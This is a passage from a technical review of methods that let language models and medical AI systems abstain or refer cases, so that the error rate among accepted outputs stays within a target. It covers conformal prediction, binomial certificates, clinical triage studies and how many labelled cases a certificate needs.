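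They tested the method on trivia questions from TriviaQA, in batches of 500, with a target of at most 5% wrong answers among those accepted. They accepted about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, an open model from 2023. About a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, so this amounts to accepting about 40% of all its answers. OPT-13B, an older model, got about half the questions wrong, and they could accept almost none of its answers at the same target. Across 500 repetitions, the share of wrong answers among those accepted stayed within the target on average. Reducing the number of labelled answers from 2,000 to 500, which left 150 for calibration, only slightly reduced the number of accepted answers.

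In the radiology experiment, a model was trained to write reports from chest X-rays, using 43,300 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of hospital scans. A program called CheXbert checked each generated report and the radiologist's report for 14 observations. A generated report counted as correct if the two reports matched on at least 12 of them.

The average error again stayed within the target, but the method accepted a smaller share of the correct reports than it had of the trivia answers. One generated report wrongly described an enlarged heart, and the method declined it because its score of 0.194 was below the threshold of 0.592.

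### Deleting the doubtful parts

Rejecting a long answer outright can waste correct content. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed splitting each answer into separate claims, scoring them and deleting those that score too low. They set the threshold using split conformal prediction. For each calibration answer, the operator finds the highest score of any false claim. With 99 answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores, and the software deletes every claim at or below it.

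By the usual rank argument, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%, in which case all the claims that remain above the threshold are true.

The threshold has to be above the highest-scoring false claim in nine out of ten answers, so deletion can also remove many true claims that score below it. Wang and colleagues raise this objection, and Gui and colleagues object that the answers become vague.

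The 90% figure also applies to all answers, including any left empty, which contain no false claims. If the method deletes every claim in half the answers, up to 20% of the others could still contain a false claim. Single-answer prediction sets have the same problem.

In 2023 Victor Quach and colleagues added a language model's answers to a set until it contained an acceptable one with a chosen probability. Gui and colleagues tested this method on TriviaQA and found that more than 40% of the sets had at least four different answers. For nearly 30% of the questions, fewer than a fifth of the answers in the set were acceptable, and the user still had to work out which ones.

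### Certifying one threshold

An operator who needs a single answer and a fixed threshold can go back to the exact binomial limit. Wang and colleagues' COIN method does this with delta set to 5%. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, using half of its 10,956 multiple-choice questions for calibration. With a 15% target, they reported that COIN accepted 85% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B, an open Chinese model, compared with 49% for Conformal Alignment.

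This comparison favours COIN. Wang and colleagues repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. Whenever a method's error on the test half exceeded the target, they recorded the method as having accepted none of the correct answers. Conformal Alignment is designed to meet the target only on average, so its error can exceed the target on many splits even when the method works as intended.

The scoring rule probably also explains an odd result with Vicuna-13B, another open model. At a 25% target, the version of COIN that uses Hoeffding's inequality scored 92%, while the exact version scored 79%. Hoeffding's limit is never lower than the exact one, so using it cannot lead to more accepted answers from the same data. But a more cautious threshold exceeds the target on fewer splits, so fewer splits score zero.

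COIN's guarantee also has a gap. The formula accepts a threshold only if it and every stricter one pass at the full delta, which would be a valid fixed-sequence test as in *Learn then Test*. But the strictest threshold accepts only one answer, and even if that answer is correct, the upper limit on the error rate is 95%, so the formula would never certify any threshold at the targets tested. Elsewhere the paper describes taking the largest threshold whose own limit passes. This does accept answers, but it searches many thresholds without correcting for multiple testing. Balaji notes that a similar search, which starts at the first threshold that passes, has no proof of validity. An operator can avoid the problem by choosing in advance a starting threshold that accepts enough answers.

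In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds for groups of questions, such as easy and hard ones. Despite the title, they use the exact binomial limit, not conformal risk control. They divide delta among the groups but, like Wang and colleagues, not among the 100 thresholds they try for each group. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, none of 500 trials broke the limit for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, but the acceptance rate was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with one threshold for all questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, the method accepted none of Qwen's answers, and Llama's worst group exceeded the limit by 1.4 points.

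### The linear rule in *LEC*

*LEC* drops delta in order to accept more answers. It chooses the loosest threshold for which

errors + 1 ≤ alpha × accepted answers

With a 5% target and 500 accepted calibration answers, this allows 24 errors. The exact binomial limit with delta at 5% allows only 16, even for a threshold fixed in advance.

The table shows the share of correct answers accepted on TriviaQA at a 5% target, with about 4,000 calibration questions. A dash means no threshold qualified.

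| Model | *LEC* | Exact binomial limit | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.1% | 23.8% | – |
| Vicuna-7B | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.9% | 62.4% | – |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 75.4% | 71.4% | 53.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 99.96% | 99.4% | 95.0% |

The choice of model matters far more here than the choice of method. The error rate among accepted answers stayed within the target on average. For one model on CommonsenseQA, the error rate averaged 4.97% over 500 splits against a target of 5%, so it probably exceeded the target on nearly half of them.

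*LEC* states that the chance of error among accepted answers is at most alpha for any exchangeable data, but this is not true in general. Suppose the score is unrelated to whether an answer is correct, 10% of the model's answers are wrong, and alpha is 5%. The rule finds a threshold whenever the 20 top-scoring calibration answers contain no errors, which happens 12% of the time. Whichever threshold it chooses, 10% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

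The proof borrows its argument from conformal risk control, which, as Balaji points out, does not apply directly to selective error.

The failure is likely to be small with thousands of calibration answers and an informative score, as in the published tests. But an operator who wants a guarantee for any score should use a method that accounts for these lucky calibration sets. A certificate accounts for them through delta, and conformal selection does so by counting batches with no accepted outputs as zero.

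Bai and Jin's e-value method is another option for batches. Its acceptance rule is like Benjamini and Hochberg's, with e-values in place of p-values. The loss can be a matter of degree rather than just right or wrong, so an operator could limit the average share of false statements in the accepted summaries.

### Abstaining or asking another model

Some systems check the evidence before deciding whether to answer. The system in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses a language model to split a scientific claim or question into conditions that must hold. A second model compares each condition with sentences from the literature and estimates the probability that the evidence supports it and the probability that the evidence contradicts it. The confidence score is the largest gap between these two probabilities across the critical conditions, and the system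 abstains if the score is too low.

This score can be high when most of the evidence is missing. In the version for medical questions, the system answers "yes" if the evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none. If one condition has a gap of 0.95 and two others have no evidence, the system answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.95. If there are many such cases, an operator who needs a certificate could accept fewer answers.

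When a model's confidence is too low, a system can pass the question to a second model and abstain only if that model's confidence is also too low. In 2025, Jung, Brahman and Choi built such a chain of language models to judge other models' outputs, using the exact binomial limit to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with human judges.

*LEC* does the same for question answering. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3% of the questions, and the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B alone answered 33.4%. When LLaMA took over the questions Qwen was unsure about, the pair answered 33.9%, barely more than LLaMA alone. But the pair was cheaper to run, because Qwen handled about half of the accepted questions.

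The operator has to choose the two models' thresholds together, because the second model gets only the questions on which the first had low confidence, and these are probably harder than the calibration set as a whole. In the experiment, calibrating each model separately to the same target error rate gave the combined system an error rate above the target.

### When the grader is wrong

All these methods limit the share of accepted outputs that the grader would mark as wrong, which may differ from the share that are actually wrong. If the reference answer is "1945", the reply "It was not 1945" scores 0.4 on the usual version of ROUGE-L, enough to count as correct in Gui and colleagues' trivia tests. In their radiology test, a generated report could miss two of the radiologist's findings and still pass. In some of its tests, *LEC* uses a language model as the grader and by default counts answers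 that are "partially wrong" as correct.

Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with a grader that requires the answer and the reference to imply each other, and the average error stayed within the target. *LEC* reports the same. Defenders can cite these tests as evidence that the methods work with any grader, but the tests could not reveal a grader's mistakes because each used the same grader to calibrate the method and to check the results.

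Even when a grader is accurate overall, the error rate among accepted outputs can be much higher than its verdicts indicate. Suppose it wrongly passes 25 of 1,000 outputs and makes no other mistakes. The operator accepts 400 outputs, of which the grader would mark 20 as wrong, or 5%. If all 25 mistakes are among the accepted outputs, the true error rate is 45/400, or 11.3%. Mistakes could plausibly be concentrated this way in Conformal Alignment, because its score is trained to predict the grader's verdict and may be high for outputs that the grader wrongly passes.

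Human graders are a better answer. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's verdicts can differ from those of human experts, and suggest using human evaluations instead. This may be affordable, since their method works with about 500 labelled outputs. The guarantee then depends on how reliable the experts are, and Jung, Brahman and Choi's guarantee of agreement with human judges has the same limit.

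An operator who can't afford that many expert labels can have experts check a smaller random sample of the outputs that the rule accepts and the software grader passes, since the certificate doesn't count errors in those outputs. If the experts find no errors in a sample of 59, the exact binomial limit on the error rate among all such outputs is 5%, with 95% confidence. Together with a certificate for a 5% target, this limits the true selective error to about 10%. If both use a delta of 5%, the probability that the combined limit fails is at most 10%.

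## Use in hospitals and by people who see the guarantee, 2022 to 2026

Pathologists examine every biopsy, so hospitals hold large collections of expert labels. Researchers have used them to test rules that let software decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a clinician. When there are two possible diagnoses, a common rule is to accept the software's diagnosis if its conformal prediction set contains only one of them, and otherwise to refer the case to a clinician.

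### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied the method to biopsies from a prostate cancer screening trial in Stockholm. They trained the software on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated it on 837 and tested it on 794 from other men. All the slides came from the same laboratory and scanners.

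Without referral, the software got 14 of the 794 biopsies wrong. With a coverage target of 99.9%, it referred 175 (22%) and classified the other 619. It got one of those wrong, calling a cancer benign, so the selective error was 0.16%. By comparison, Olsson and colleagues cite an error rate of 2% for pathologists.

The calibration set was too small to support a 99.9% guarantee. Olsson and colleagues calibrated benign and cancerous biopsies separately, and only 366 of the 837 biopsies contained cancer. By the rank argument, a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 cases in each class. With fewer, every prediction set should contain both diagnoses. Their formula leaves out the added 1, so the software could call a biopsy benign if it looked less like cancer than all 366 calibration cancers. The probability that a new cancer does so is at most 1/367, or 0.27%. In the test, the software missed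 1 of 354 cancers, or 0.28%.

Olsson and colleagues also tested the software on 179 biopsies with rare forms of cancer or harmless tissue that resembles cancer. It referred 143 of them (80%) and misread 3 of the other 36. Without referral, it made 44 errors. The paper reports the 3 errors as 2% of all 179 biopsies, but the selective error, which counts only the 36 that were not referred, was 8%.

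The guarantee did not hold at other hospitals or with a different make of scanner. On 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, error rates did not match the chosen levels. When Olsson and colleagues trained the software on images from one make of scanner and tested it on 449 from another, the sets missed the true diagnosis more often than allowed at every confidence level. A statistical test needed about 49 slides to detect the change of scanner and 10 or 12 to detect the change of hospital. A hospital could run such a test before relying on the software, though a smaller change would take more slides to detect.

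The rule was less useful for grading how aggressive a cancer was. With 80% target coverage, only 37% of the cancers received a single, correct grade. Specialists often disagree about grades too. On 87 biopsies graded by 23 specialists, the prediction sets included 83% of the individual grades they gave.

Referral prevents errors only if the clinician gets the referred cases right. Olsson and colleagues estimated the combined accuracy of software and pathologists by assuming expert accuracy on those cases. They used stored slides and did not report patient outcomes. They list the lack of prospective validation as a limitation, although they call the Stavanger slides prospective validation in one caption.

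### Lung cancer and TRUECAM

TRUECAM distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on digitised slides. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built it from a network modified to recognise unfamiliar inputs, a filter that discards uninformative parts of each slide, and conformal prediction (*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, 2026).

The main test of TRUECAM used patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, with 100 for calibration and 89 for testing. It covered 20 trained models, with the patients split 500 ways for each. The original network misclassified 14 of the 89 test patients on average. With a 95% coverage target, TRUECAM referred about 15 (17%) and misclassified just under 4 of the other 74, a selective error of about 5%.

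Referral accounts for only part of this improvement. Before any referral, the modified network and the filter raised accuracy from about 84% to 90%, which alone would reduce the 14 errors to about 9. Referring 15 patients then removed about 5 more errors.

These results are averages over 10,000 runs, but a hospital would calibrate only once. About one in six calibration sets of this size gives true coverage below 93%, according to the Beta formula for coverage. A set of 100 calibration patients is barely enough for a 99% target. At that target, a version without the filter had a selective error of 1.9%, but fewer than half of the patients received a single, correct diagnosis.

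Xiaoge Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on a second public collection, after recalibrating on 100 of its patients. Recalibration restored the sets' target coverage on the remaining 316, but the software narrowed far fewer cases to a single diagnosis. With the 99% target and no filter, only about a fifth of those patients received a single, correct diagnosis.

Neither diagnosis is right for a slide without cancer, so coverage fell to 47.7% when half the slides showed non-cancerous lung tissue. Screening out unfamiliar slides raised coverage to 93.1%, but the screen also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides.

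The paper includes 3,123 slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's slides rather than testing a finished system there, and they reported overall accuracy, not the error among accepted cases.

Zhang said in a Hong Kong Polytechnic University news release (PolyU, 2026) that TRUECAM can help handle clear-cut cases while pathologists review the uncertain ones. The team used existing slides and has not yet tested this arrangement in a working clinic. It left the effect on patients to future prospective studies.

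### Ruling out a condition on a scan

Doctors often order a scan to rule something out. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), which draws on interviews with radiologists, gives the example of a patient with a suspected stroke. The usual clot-dissolving drug is unsafe if there is bleeding in the brain, so the doctor needs to know how often a "no bleeding" reading is wrong.

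Class-by-class coverage, which Olsson and colleagues used, limits the share of cancers that the software calls benign, but not the share of benign readings that are really cancers. Conformal triage, released in 2024 and demonstrated on head scans, addresses the second problem. It sorts patients into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups, and guarantees that a high share of the low-risk and high-risk readings are correct. In effect, it limits selective error separately for each of those two kinds of reading. The guarantee can hold even if a hospital's scans differ from the training data, as long as the calibration scans match those in use.

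It also depends on how common the condition is. As in the earlier example of label shift, if more patients have bleeding, a larger share of the "no bleeding" readings will be wrong, even if the software works just as before. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) is about this problem.

### Moving a rule to new patients

Other medical studies also suggest that a rule needs local calibration cases. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on 1,000 images from an outside collection and tested on another 1,000. Coverage was 94.6% against a 95% target, a shortfall that could easily be due to chance.

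Results were worse when researchers kept the original calibration. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports that the coverage of prediction sets with a 90% target fell from 90.4% on the original source to 84.2% on an outside collection. The system also had an acceptance rule, fitted to the original source, which accepted 32.4% of cases there, with 2.1% errors. On the outside collection it accepted only 11.5% of cases, yet 7.0% of those were wrong.

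Software can also fail to become any more cautious with a new group of patients. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports tests of four conformal methods for pancreatic cancer on patients from a different cohort. The best method reached 85.3% coverage against a 95% target. It gave every patient a single answer, so it referred nobody and was wrong for 14.7% of patients. Weighting the cases to correct for covariate shift left coverage unchanged at 84.7%.

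Conformal prediction can reduce errors at a new hospital and still exceed its error limit. In *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design*, it cut errors among persistently ill patients in an outside group from 53.7% to 31%, but the chosen confidence level allowed only 25%.

### What people do with a prediction set

A clinician who takes over a referred case may also see the prediction set. Jessica Hullman's group tested whether such sets help people label photographs (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*). The researchers recruited 600 people online and divided them equally into four groups. One group saw no predictions, and the others saw the model's top prediction, its top ten predictions, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Only the top-one and top-ten predictions came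 with softmax outputs.

Each person labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet, choosing from 1,000 possible labels, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Four photographs were of the kind the model had been calibrated on. The other 12 had severe distortions, such as blur, snow or frost. Average accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the model's top prediction, 64% with its top ten and 66% with prediction sets.

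These averages combine types of photograph with very different results. The table gives accuracy estimates from the researchers' statistical model. "Easy" and "hard" refer to how well the classifier did, and a dash marks a result that the paper shows only in a chart.

| Photographs | No predictions | Top prediction | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, about 8 labels per set | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
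| Distorted, easy | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, about 30 labels per set | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, about 91 labels per set | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

People did better with the model's top prediction than with a set when that prediction was reliable. Sets helped most when the model was often wrong but the set was still fairly small. For hard, familiar photographs with about 51 labels per set, accuracy with sets was only 52.8%. When sets were largest, people who saw them did no better than people who saw no predictions, while the top one or top ten predictions misled people.

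People may not pick the right label even when the set contains it. In the experiment, the sets for hard, distorted photographs contained the right label 90% of the time, but people chose it only about half the time. The experiment did not test what happens when coverage falls sharply, because the sets for these photographs grew large enough to keep coverage high.

Dongping Zhang and colleagues describe two other experiments. Babbar and colleagues compared prediction sets with a single top prediction on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. People who saw sets reported more trust in the model and found it more useful, but with only 15 people in each group, the study was too small to detect a difference in accuracy. Straitouri and Rodriguez let some people choose any of 16 labels and made others choose from the prediction set. People restricted to the set tended to be more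 accurate when the model was well calibrated. But they could not be right when the set omitted the true label, so the benefit depends on the sets containing the true label as often as guaranteed.

### Whether the guarantee helps with one decision

Many medical researchers present conformal prediction as a way to judge predictions for individual patients. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* argues that a clinical model must show how far to trust its prediction for each patient, and that prediction sets do this. If a set contains both "will respond" and "will not respond", the measurements are not enough to decide between them, and the patient needs closer monitoring or more tests.

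*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions with about 500 calibration cases, describes the method as giving an uncertainty bound for each individual. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a multiple sclerosis study calibrated on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients, makes the same claim in its title.

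Hullman and colleagues object that coverage is an average over patients and calibration sets, and that no distribution-free method can usefully guarantee it for each patient. They also point out that a doctor cannot tell from a prediction set how likely each of its members is. Their example is a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs that patients send in. The doctor may need to act on melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing melanoma is much worse than missing psoriasis.

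Suppose a missed melanoma is 50 times as harmful as a biopsy. The doctor should then order a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma is above 2%. The doctor cannot make this decision from a prediction set alone. If the set contains psoriasis and melanoma, the probability of melanoma could be 1% or 60%, and if it contains only psoriasis, the probability could still be 3%.

Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that prediction sets suit one kind of decision-maker, someone who wants the best result in the worst case. Recent work by Kiyani and others found the sets optimal for that goal. A doctor with that goal would order a biopsy whenever the set included melanoma, which may be sensible for a deadly disease but would be wasteful if most of those patients had psoriasis.

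The critics are right about the single patient, but an average error rate is useful to a hospital setting a referral policy, because the hospital will apply the same rule to thousands of people. This holds only if the rate covers the accepted cases and the calibration patients resemble those the hospital will see. A doctor treating one patient would do better with accurate probabilities for people with similar features. Some methods calibrate probabilities across many overlapping groups, but Hullman and colleagues consider them impractical when there are more than a few possible diagnoses, because they need too much data.

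## How many labelled cases a certificate needs, and how far to believe one that is issued, 2014 to 2026

An operator can follow a sound procedure, label a few hundred outputs and still get no certificate. Priye and colleagues therefore separate validity from availability. A valid procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most delta. Availability is the chance that the data are sufficient to issue a certificate, so a procedure that never issues one is valid but has zero availability.

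### From the width of an interval to the chance of passing

Statisticians usually plan a sample by deciding how wide an interval they can tolerate. Måns Thulin published formulas for this in 2014, in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. With n cases and a true error rate of p, the average width of an exact two-sided 95% interval is roughly

3.92 × √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n

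An exact interval is 1/n wider than a good approximate one, almost regardless of the true error rate p. If p is 5% and the operator wants an interval 5 percentage points wide on average, the exact method needs 329 cases, about 40 more than a common approximation needs. An exact one-sided upper limit is only 1/(2n) higher than the approximate one, or a quarter of a percentage point with 200 cases.

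A certificate requires the upper limit to fall below alpha. Whether it does depends on how many errors the sample happens to contain, so an operator has to plan for the probability of passing as well as the average interval width.

### The certification floor

The easiest sample to certify is one with no errors. A single threshold fixed in advance then passes if (1 − alpha)^n is at most delta, where n is the number of accepted calibration cases. An operator who tries G thresholds and divides delta equally among them needs

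(1 − alpha)^n ≤ delta/G

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − alpha), which is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(G/delta) / (−ln(1 − alpha))

With alpha and delta both at 10% and 20 thresholds, this is 5.30/0.105, or 50.3, so the operator needs at least 51 accepted cases with no errors. Balaji calls this minimum the certification floor. It rises to 104 if alpha is 5%.

Testing one threshold at the full delta lowers these floors to 22 and 45. Before a fixed-sequence test, *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the lower floors to remove every threshold that accepts too few calibration cases to pass even with no errors, because starting with such a threshold would end the search.

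Real samples usually contain errors, and each error raises the number of accepted cases needed. For a target error rate of 10%, an operator with 20 thresholds needs 51 accepted cases if none are wrong, but about 195 if 5% are wrong.

### The chance of getting a certificate

Priye and colleagues calculate availability from the exact binomial test. For n accepted cases, let e* be the largest number of errors with which the threshold still passes, meaning the largest whole number for which

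P(Bin(n, alpha) ≤ e*) ≤ delta

The threshold passes exactly when the sample contains e* errors or fewer. If the true selective error is r, the number of errors follows Bin(n, r), and therefore

availability = P(Bin(n, r) ≤ e*)

If even an error-free sample would fail, availability is zero.

Suppose alpha is 10%, delta is 5% and the true error rate is 5%. Certifying a single threshold takes at least 29 labelled cases. With 29 cases the test allows no errors, so the operator gets a certificate only 23% of the time. With 103 cases it allows 5 errors, and the chance of getting a certificate rises to 59%. With 179 cases it allows 11 errors, and the chance is above 80%.

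An operator who wants a separate certificate for each of several groups, such as each tool an AI agent can use, has to divide delta among them. The table shows how many accepted cases each group then needs for 80% availability, with the same target and true error rate.

| Groups | Accepted cases per group | Accepted cases in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
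| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The number of labelled cases needed per group grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the total grows quickly because every group needs its own cases.

The gap between the true error rate and the target matters much more. If the true rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 accepted cases, or about 670,000 in all. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a margin one fifth as wide takes roughly 25 times as many cases. A slightly better model or score can therefore save more labelling than any change to the statistical method.

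These figures count accepted cases only. If the rule accepts 60% of cases, the operator has to label about 300 to expect 179 accepted ones. The number accepted also varies by chance. In an example from Priye and colleagues, a rule accepts half of all cases and never errs, and the operator labels 58 cases. The expected number accepted is 29, exactly the minimum needed, but the operator gets at least 29 only 55% of the time.

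*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) reports how many labelled events are needed to certify software that suppresses false alarms in intensive care. On its development data, certifying a 5% limit on the error rate took about 4,000 calibration events with 885 candidate settings and 2,000 with 59. Even 8,000 were not enough for a 2% limit. For a 1% limit with 59 candidates, no sample size would be enough, because the model's own error rate was above 1% at the lowest useful level of suppression.

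Having few labels can also put an error limit out of reach for a valid certificate, even when a less careful method appears to meet it. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) compares valid certificates for groups of extracted fields with a popular but invalid shortcut, using about 200 calibration documents. At a 20% error limit, the certificates accepted 29.4% of fields and the shortcut accepted 34.8%. At 10%, they accepted 3.0% and 10.7% respectively. At 5%, the certificates accepted no fields, while the shortcut accepted 4.7% but had an average error rate above the limit.

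*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) supplements a small set of human-labelled cases with many labelled by software, then uses the human labels to correct the result. This helps most when the software is nearly always right, because the correction is then small and varies little. However, the minimum number of human labels stays the same. Even if the software labels every accepted output as correct, ruling out an error rate above alpha among those outputs takes as many error-free human-labelled cases as it would without the software.

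### Certifying groups, merging them and falling back

Priye and colleagues measured availability on four tasks, using one trained model per task and setting delta to 10%. The table shows the share of cases accepted with a single certificate for all cases and with a separate certificate for each group.

| Task | Groups | 20% error limit: one certificate / every group | 10% error limit: one certificate / every group |
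|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 4 | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Comment moderation | 5 | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Film recommendations | 18 | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

Splitting the cases into groups can increase acceptance. For recommendations with a 20% limit, acceptance was 79% with two groups and 65% with a single certificate. Separate thresholds let the system accept more from a reliable group without accepting more errors from a weaker one. With more groups, the shortage of cases in each outweighs this benefit.

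An operator can merge small groups until each has enough cases. Priye and colleagues order the groups from most to least reliable and search for the best places to divide that order. They fix the number of merged groups in advance so that the search cannot improve the result simply by making the groups larger. In simulations where the planner knew the true error rates, this method raised the share of cases accepted by an average of 15.7 percentage points compared with merging groups to equalise their size.

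Most of that gain disappeared when the planner had to estimate the rates. Choosing the merger with the best estimated result gained only 0.5 points, because the highest estimate is often high by luck. In a separate set of simulations, building candidate mergers on one part of the planning data and choosing among them on another gained 6.0 points. But compared with mergers made in random order, the average gain was 2.1 points and the median was zero. The elaborate search seems to add little beyond the benefit of choosing on fresh data.

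Merging also means that a certificate covers the groups' combined error rate, not each group's own. Suppose two tools are equally common among accepted calls, and one is wrong 2% of the time and the other 14%. Their combined error rate is 8%, so together they can pass a 10% limit that the second tool would fail alone. Priye and colleagues advise against merging groups that have to stay distinct for legal or fairness reasons. In tests on requests to a conversational assistant, forbidding mergers across 18 named scenarios lowered acceptance by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six of the scenarios received any certificate.

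The operator can also keep the groups and divide delta unevenly. The overall guarantee holds as long as the shares add up to no more than delta and the operator fixes them before certification. Giving larger shares to groups close to passing raised acceptance by 3.8 points on average when the planner knew the true rates, and by 1.1 points with noisy estimates.

Prediction sets with many possible labels have a similar problem. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) clusters labels and calibrates one threshold per cluster, using the overall threshold for labels left out of the clusters. Coverage then holds for each cluster, but for each label only if the labels in a cluster have the same distribution of scores.

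A hierarchy of groups lets an operator use narrow groups where there are enough labelled cases and broader ones elsewhere. Salem and colleagues first try the threshold for a question's narrowest group, such as hard science questions. If that group has no certificate, or the answer's score does not pass, they try the next broader group, and finally the threshold for all questions. An answer accepted at a broader level carries only that level's guarantee, so a small group without its own certificate still has no separate guarantee.

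The broader threshold also applies to cases that are harder than average, because the narrower groups' thresholds have already accepted the easy ones. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate each broader group only on the cases left over from the narrower ones. For the model Qwen3-4B on school science questions, this lowered acceptance from 84.9% to 58.4%, and dividing delta among the groups lowered it further to 47.8%.

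Their default version uses the same data to set the narrow thresholds and to calibrate on the cases left over, so the exact proof no longer holds. A second version uses separate data for each level, which lowers acceptance by 0.6 to 5.5 points on the same questions. They also drop groups with fewer than 30 calibration cases. That cutoff is just above the minimum of 29 for one test with a 10% target and delta at 5%, but dividing delta among five groups raises the minimum to 44, so a group of 30 cannot pass.

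### Reasoning traces with few graded problems

Expert labels are expensive, and many operators have only about a hundred. Balaji tested certificates at that scale using about 37,000 graded reasoning traces (the step-by-step solutions a language model writes before its answer) from seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Traces that share a problem are dependent, so each calibration set used one trace per problem and contained only 67 to 158 cases.

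Balaji trained five scores to predict whether a solution was correct. One used the probabilities of the words the model wrote, and another was a probe of its internal activations. Two used different methods to decode those activations into words at each step, and tracked how the words changed. The last measured how the meaning changed from one written step to the next.

The standard procedure used up to 20 thresholds and divided a delta of 10% equally among them. Balaji repeated it on 1,000 random splits and focused on three of the scores, giving 21 model-score pairs. The more useful test set the target at three quarters of the model's overall error rate, since accepting every prediction already meets a target equal to that rate.

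At this stricter target, the procedure accepted 5% of solutions on average. The firing probability, which is the chance that a procedure issues any certificate, was 10% or less for 15 of the 21 pairs. The averages include the cases in which the procedure issued no certificate and so accepted no solutions. When it did issue one at the easier target, it typically accepted between a third and most of the solutions.

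The minimum number of error-free accepted cases needed for a certificate explains much of this. Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 9% of problems and had 74 calibration cases. Even at the easier target, the procedure needed at least 58 accepted cases without an error, so the score would have had to rank all of the roughly seven wrong solutions among the bottom 16. At a fixed 5% target, the minimum was 104, which exceeded the size of four of the seven calibration sets, and acceptance was below 0.1% for every score.

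More accurate models did not reliably get more certificates. Across the seven models, acceptance followed the quality of the score more closely than the model's accuracy, but seven models are too few to establish this.

### How often an issued certificate is wrong

Delta limits the share of all calibration sets that lead to a false certificate, including the sets that lead to none. An operator who holds a certificate wants to know something different: how often the certificates that the procedure issues are wrong. Balaji proves a limit on this in three steps:

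1. If the procedure declines everything, it accepts no errors and cannot break its target. Every failure is therefore a case in which it issued a certificate.
2. The probability that an issued certificate is wrong is the probability of failure divided by the firing probability.
3. The probability of failure is at most delta, so

P(wrong, given that a certificate was issued) ≤ delta / firing probability

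Delta divided by the firing probability bounds the share of issued certificates that are wrong, but a bound above 1 is uninformative. Suppose 1,000 operators use a procedure with delta at 10%. With a firing probability of 50%, about 500 certificates are issued and at most 100 are wrong on average, or one in five. With a firing probability of 5%, about 50 are issued, and all of them could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

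A formally valid procedure can issue only false certificates. For example, a procedure could ignore the data, accept every output in a random 5% of runs and decline every output in the rest. If the model's error rate is above the target, every certificate it issues is false, but the procedure is still valid at 95% confidence because it fails in only 5% of runs.

Real test sets are too small to show whether a certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated scores from normal distributions, where the true error can be calculated, and drew 20,000 calibration sets in each of eight settings. The table shows six of these settings, all using the standard procedure with delta at 10%.

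| Model's error rate | Target | Calibration cases | Certificates issued | Failures, all sets | Failures, issued certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16%, good score | 12% | 154 | 56% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16%, weaker score | 12% | 154 | 11% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 9% | 6.8% | 153 | 1.9% | 0.27% | 15% |
| 16%, weaker score | 8% | 154 | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 11% | 78 | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |
| 9% | 4.5% | 153 | 2 of 20,000 | 0.01% | both |

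The procedure issued a wrong certificate in at most 0.3% of calibration sets, far below the 10% that delta allows. But in the fifth setting it issued only about 70 certificates, and about 50 of them were wrong. When few or no safe thresholds accept enough cases, a threshold usually passes only by chance, and unsafe thresholds can pass that way too.

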